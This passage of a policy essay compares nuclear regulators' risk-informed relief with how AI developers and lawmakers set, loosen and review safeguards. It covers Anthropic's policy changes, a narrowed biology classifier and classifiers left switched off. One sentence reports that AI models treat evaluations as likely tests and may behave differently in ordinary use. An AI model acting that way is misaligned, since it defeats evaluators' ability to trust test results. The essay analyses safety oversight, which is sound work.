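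South Texas has a much longer record, going back to its 2001 exemption. Before 2024 the plant had only one precursor, in 1993. In 2024 it had three: an automatic shutdown, a loss of outside power, and a faulty relief valve that the NRC's preliminary analysis treated as out of action for a year.

South Texas's two reactors had three precursors in the 23 years from 2002 to 2024. At the fleet's average rate for 2015 to 2024, two reactors would have had between three and four over that time. A single site has too few precursors for either the long quiet period or the cluster in 2024 to show whether relief was safe.

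A study of the whole fleet could use Hausman's method with the date each reactor adopted a program. Licensees volunteered, so the first adopters may have been better run, and a direct comparison with other plants could make the program look better than it is. Comparing each plant's change over time would reduce this problem. The approvals after 2018 would also help, because many similar plants adopted the same relief a few years apart.

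The study would need to measure failures of the parts whose requirements were relaxed. If, for illustration, each of the 13,755 parts that South Texas moved to lighter treatment failed once a century on average, there would be about 138 failures a year. An increase of a third would raise that to about 183, and the change would be clear in a single year's data. A one-third increase in precursors could go unnoticed for a decade, even in data from the whole fleet.

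The NRC already receives failure data through a program run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety organization. But that program covers only key components, which may exclude many of the relieved parts. South Texas also changed how it recorded some failures when it adopted the exemption. The NRC would therefore need plants' internal repair records from before and after each approval, with the same definition of failure throughout.

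## Using AI risk estimates to trim minimum safeguards

The NRC had built up fixed rules for decades before it began relaxing them based on risk estimates, but AI regulators have very few to relax yet. At the end of 2026, the main laws on the most capable AI models require developers to assess dangers, publish safety plans and report accidents, but mostly let them choose their own protections. Companies have begun to loosen those protections, and New York's governor has raised the possibility of fixed protections.

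A minimum safeguard is a protection that an AI developer must have in place regardless of its own risk estimate, much like a deterministic requirement at a reactor.

### What the law fixes

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), these large companies must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Every developer of a covered model must publish a report on the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. The state's public records law does not cover the incident reports.

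None of these duties requires a particular filter, test or shutdown mechanism. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". A required kill switch would be a minimum safeguard in the strict sense.

California's SB 53 is similar. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, describes it as requiring developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments and protective measures. The European Union's AI Act goes further in banning some AI systems outright, regardless of developers' risk estimates. But for the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act's code of practice calls for signatories to model and estimate risks by "state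 of the art" methods, which it does not define.

Even the reporting duties may not last. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### What companies have promised, and changed

Most of the actual protections exist only in companies' own frameworks, which were a foundation for the European and state laws, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists eight versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic 2026). The table shows some of the changes.

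| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longest gap between rounds of capability tests goes from three months to six | Relaxation |
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programs | Addition |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Relaxation |
| February 2026 | Complete rewrite, which adds published risk reports and safety roadmaps | Both |
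| April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers | Addition |

Anthropic lengthened the gap between tests after finishing one round three days late, explaining that rushing would make the tests worse. That reason is fair and resembles those licensees gave for testing valves less often. The company called its change concerning insiders minor, and made it in the same month that it first released a model with the safeguards that accompany that security standard. Anthropic's public summary includes no numerical risk estimate for either change.

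The February 2026 rewrite mattered more. The first version of the policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The company argued that, given the competition, following such a principle blindly would not make the world safer. That could be true, since one careful company's pause does little if less careful companies carry on. But the argument is based on what competitors do rather than on the danger of Anthropic's own models, and Riccio made the same complaint about nuclear plants in newly competitive electricity markets. A later version states that Anthropic remains free to pause, but this is not a minimum safeguard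 because the company can choose not to.

A nuclear licensee needs the NRC's approval to loosen a license term. Under a voluntary AI framework, the same company writes the requirement, estimates the risk and decides whether the estimate justifies a change. In nuclear terms, such a system appears closer to risk-based than to risk-informed, because no outside rule remains in force if the estimate is wrong.

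### A biology filter that Anthropic narrowed

In August 2026 Anthropic loosened a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use. The safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous biology requests and diverts them to a less capable model. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. A revised classifier cut diversions by about 85 percent in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

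The company had chosen the broad block so that it could release the model weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a precise filter. As a result, people asking about lab results or symptoms got the weaker model. To narrow the filter, staff rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The narrower filter still blocked professional virology, toxicology and molecular design.

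This looks like a sensible change, as dropping the recombiners was. But it shares a weakness with the NRC's decision on hydrogen monitors, because Anthropic published a figure for the reduction in diverted requests and none for the added danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every million biology requests are dangerous. The old filter diverts 200,000 requests and misses one of the 20. The new one diverts 30,000, which is 85 percent fewer. That percentage would be the same whether the new filter missed one dangerous request or four.

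Anthropic also adds protections. Six weeks later it gave a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company also temporarily widened its cybersecurity margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. Nothing like the backfit rule applies when a company adds a protection to its own product, so the legal imbalance that shaped the nuclear programs is missing. There is probably a commercial imbalance instead, since users notice a blocked question immediately but may never hear of a dangerous one that got through.

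An estimate can also be wrong because it assumes a safeguard is running when it is not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for many contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to a commentator's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), after the company disclosed the gap, it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though no rating rose above "low". Reactor risk models have the same weakness, because they assume that plants comply with every regulation.

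### How researchers estimate AI risk

Most published work measures what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability is a source of risk rather than a measure of it, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and what defenses are in place.

The newer methods follow the chain from capability to harm, as PRA does. In one that Murray and colleagues published in 2025, and that Jackson and colleagues summarize, analysts multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage done. With invented figures for one type of cyberattack:

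- without AI, 200 attempts a year × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year;
- with AI, 300 attempts a year × 0.08 × $2 million = $48 million a year.

The risk from AI is the difference, $28 million. The first line comes from historical records. For the second, the analysts show experts a model's scores on standard tests and ask how much such a model would help at each step. They have also tried using language models instead of human experts. A computer then draws many combinations from the range of answers, so the result is also a range. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk across attack types, in some by making attackers more capable and in others by letting them attack more often.

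Jackson and colleagues have instead proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that can represent how one factor depends on another. It estimates the chance that a threat crosses a set limit, which might trigger an audit or a pause. The network quickly becomes unwieldy as analysts add factors, and it has no simple way to represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. A third method, by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts PRA to AI but produces broad bands of risk rather than precise probabilities, with the assumptions written down.

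Treating dependent inputs as independent is a familiar mistake in risk modeling. In the generator example, shared causes made a double failure about seven times as likely as independence would suggest. An AI risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could move together, yet Jackson and colleagues found that most current models treat all inputs as independent. A more capable AI model could plausibly improve every step of an attack at once, so this assumption may be too optimistic.

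Companies' own estimates are less numerical. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, through claims that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes that the parts on weapons and automated research are less formal still. The evaluation group METR examined the company's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported it.

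### Limits of the nuclear comparison

| | Reactor PRA | AI risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Failure data | Decades of records on pumps, valves and generators | Test scores, patchy incident reports and expert opinion |
| Design | Plants that change slowly | New models every few months or weeks |
| Shared standards | Engineering standards and NRC guidance | No agreed method |
| Outside review | Peer review, then NRC approval for relief | Short reviews on terms agreed with the developer |

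Incident records seldom show what an AI system contributed to an attack. This data problem may get worse as more attackers use AI, because researchers will lose their evidence of what attackers achieve without it. Expert judgment can fill the gap, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that its proper use and limits in this area remain underexplored. AI models also often treat evaluations as likely tests, so good behavior in an evaluation may not carry over to ordinary use.

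AI models change faster than anyone could study them by nuclear methods. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026, and another for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Opus 5.5's capabilities. It worked without pay, Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it, and METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. The NRC took more than two years to review Vogtle's special treatment application. A review that long would be useless for a model that its developer replaces within months, but ten business days is very little time to judge the risk of catastrophe.

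Another difference is that reactor PRA deals mostly with accidents, while much of the worry about AI concerns people who intend harm and will look for whichever safeguard a company has just loosened. The requirement that nuclear guards be able to defeat a fixed threat is arguably a better model for AI misuse than the relief programs, because it does not depend on an estimate of how likely an attack is.

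Some differences favor AI. A developer can tighten a filter far faster than a plant can install a pump, so the developer can undo many mistakes quickly, although it cannot recall a stolen model or dangerous advice already given. Researchers can also run experiments on how much a model helps people, but they cannot run repeated trials of a reactor meltdown.

### An estimate that aged

The best such experiment is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked individually on tasks that model part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading language models of the time, with the safety classifiers off.

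Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, both well above the actual rates. Most AI risk estimates depend on this kind of expert judgment.

The trial could not rule out that AI helped. So few people succeeded that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. If a regulator had set the limit at a doubling, for example, the trial could not have shown that these models met it.

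The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. In August Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help toward a biological weapon. In September it treated Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which covers known types of weapon. A regulator who had used the trial to drop a biology safeguard would have had to reconsider that decision within months.

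Anthropic had already treated Opus 5, an earlier model, as reaching the same threshold. In 2025, according to the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, the company released that model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help. The models therefore did not simply go from safe in 2025 to dangerous in 2026. Models from the Opus 4 series were among those in the trial, so the company and the researchers were assessing roughly the same technology. The company asked whether danger could be excluded, while the researchers asked whether help could be demonstrated. An inconclusive result supports keeping a safeguard under the first question and dropping it under the second.

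Estimates for the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, may become outdated in the same way. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of that threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* objected that this judgment depended mostly on weaknesses that human testers had found in the model's advice, and that the newest automated test dated from May. Those weaknesses are good evidence about Mythos 5.1 but weak evidence about its successor. Hong and colleagues themselves warned against basing policy on a "static determination" about current models.

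### Conditions for trimming

The nuclear cases suggest four conditions for using a risk estimate to justify removing a minimum safeguard. These conditions are inferences and have not been tested on AI, though AI researchers have independently proposed parts of them.

Relaxations and additions should meet the same standard of evidence. The backfit rule would have made it hard for the NRC to reverse some of the relaxations it could allow. A law on AI could avoid this by requiring regulators to record, when they remove a safeguard, which finding would bring it back, and by requiring no further proof once that finding is made. Unmeasured effects should also count equally in decisions to remove safeguards and decisions to add them, unlike in the NRC's decisions on hydrogen monitors and filtered vents. If one review finds an unnecessary safeguard and a missing one, the unnecessary one should stay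 until the missing one is in place. With the hydrogen rule, the relief came almost four years before the missing protection.

There should also be a limit on the total change in risk, measured from a fixed starting point. This matters more for layered software than for most reactor parts. If a dangerous request must get past four independent layers that each miss one in ten, one request in 10,000 gets through. Loosening one layer until it misses two in ten doubles that risk, and doing the same to all four raises it to 16 in 10,000. If a single jailbreak can beat several layers, the starting risk is already higher than one in 10,000. Anthropic explained its longer test intervals, narrower security standard and dropped commitment separately, and its public summary doesn't give their combined effect.

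Every estimate needs an expiry date. The NRC usually grants relief permanently, which is tolerable for a plant whose equipment changes little. For AI, relief could lapse when the developer releases a more capable model or after six months, whichever comes first, unless new tests support renewing it. Six months is a guess based on how quickly the biology evidence became outdated. The rule would need to define "more capable", or developers would have an incentive to call every release a minor update.

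The last condition is independent review by people whom the developer does not choose and whose text it cannot edit. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The limits must come first, because at Davis-Besse the NRC never recorded which one it was applying. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, saying that the new version tracked the danger better. It may well, but moving a threshold can have the same effect as lowering an estimate, so reviewers should examine both. They should also confirm that the safeguards are running, since the contractor episode shows that nobody can assume they are.

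Even if all four conditions are met, some protections should probably stay fixed regardless of any risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines fixed requirements with probabilities. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, does not accept probabilistic assessments as evidence because nobody can verify them. AI developers cannot yet give comparable guarantees about a model's behavior, since they do not fully understand how it works. They can guarantee simpler things, such as a tested way to shut a model down or quick reporting of failures, and those are the natural candidates for permanent minimums.

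### The case against fixed minimums

Fixed rules also become outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favors starting with mandatory disclosure because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The nuclear record partly supports this. Three Mile Island discredited the NRC's 1978 hydrogen rule within a year, yet the agency kept requiring recombiners until 2003. New York's threshold of 10^26 operations could fail in a similar way if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

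Strict conditions might also deter everyone from using the route. Licensees barely used the special treatment rule in its first decade. If narrowing Fable 5's filter had required a randomized trial and a two-year review, patients and doctors would have gone without its help until the model was obsolete. Under such conditions, developers might keep crude safeguards forever or lobby against any minimums.

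One answer is to set stricter conditions for larger changes. A developer could narrow a filter immediately if it published the miss rate, stayed within the limit on total risk and could restore the old version within a day. Removing a layer of protection would require the full review. The NRC follows this principle when it sorts increases in risk into bands by size, although AI risk estimates are far rougher than the nuclear ones.

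The objection is also much stronger against detailed rules than against broad ones. A list of forbidden biology topics could be out of date within months. A duty to run some working filter, measure what it misses and report when it is off would last longer, and would have applied to the contractors' conversations from the first day. It would also give developers a reason to pay for good estimates. Nuclear owners who found risk models too expensive still had to obey the fixed rules, whereas an AI developer with no minimum safeguards can skip both the estimate and the protection.
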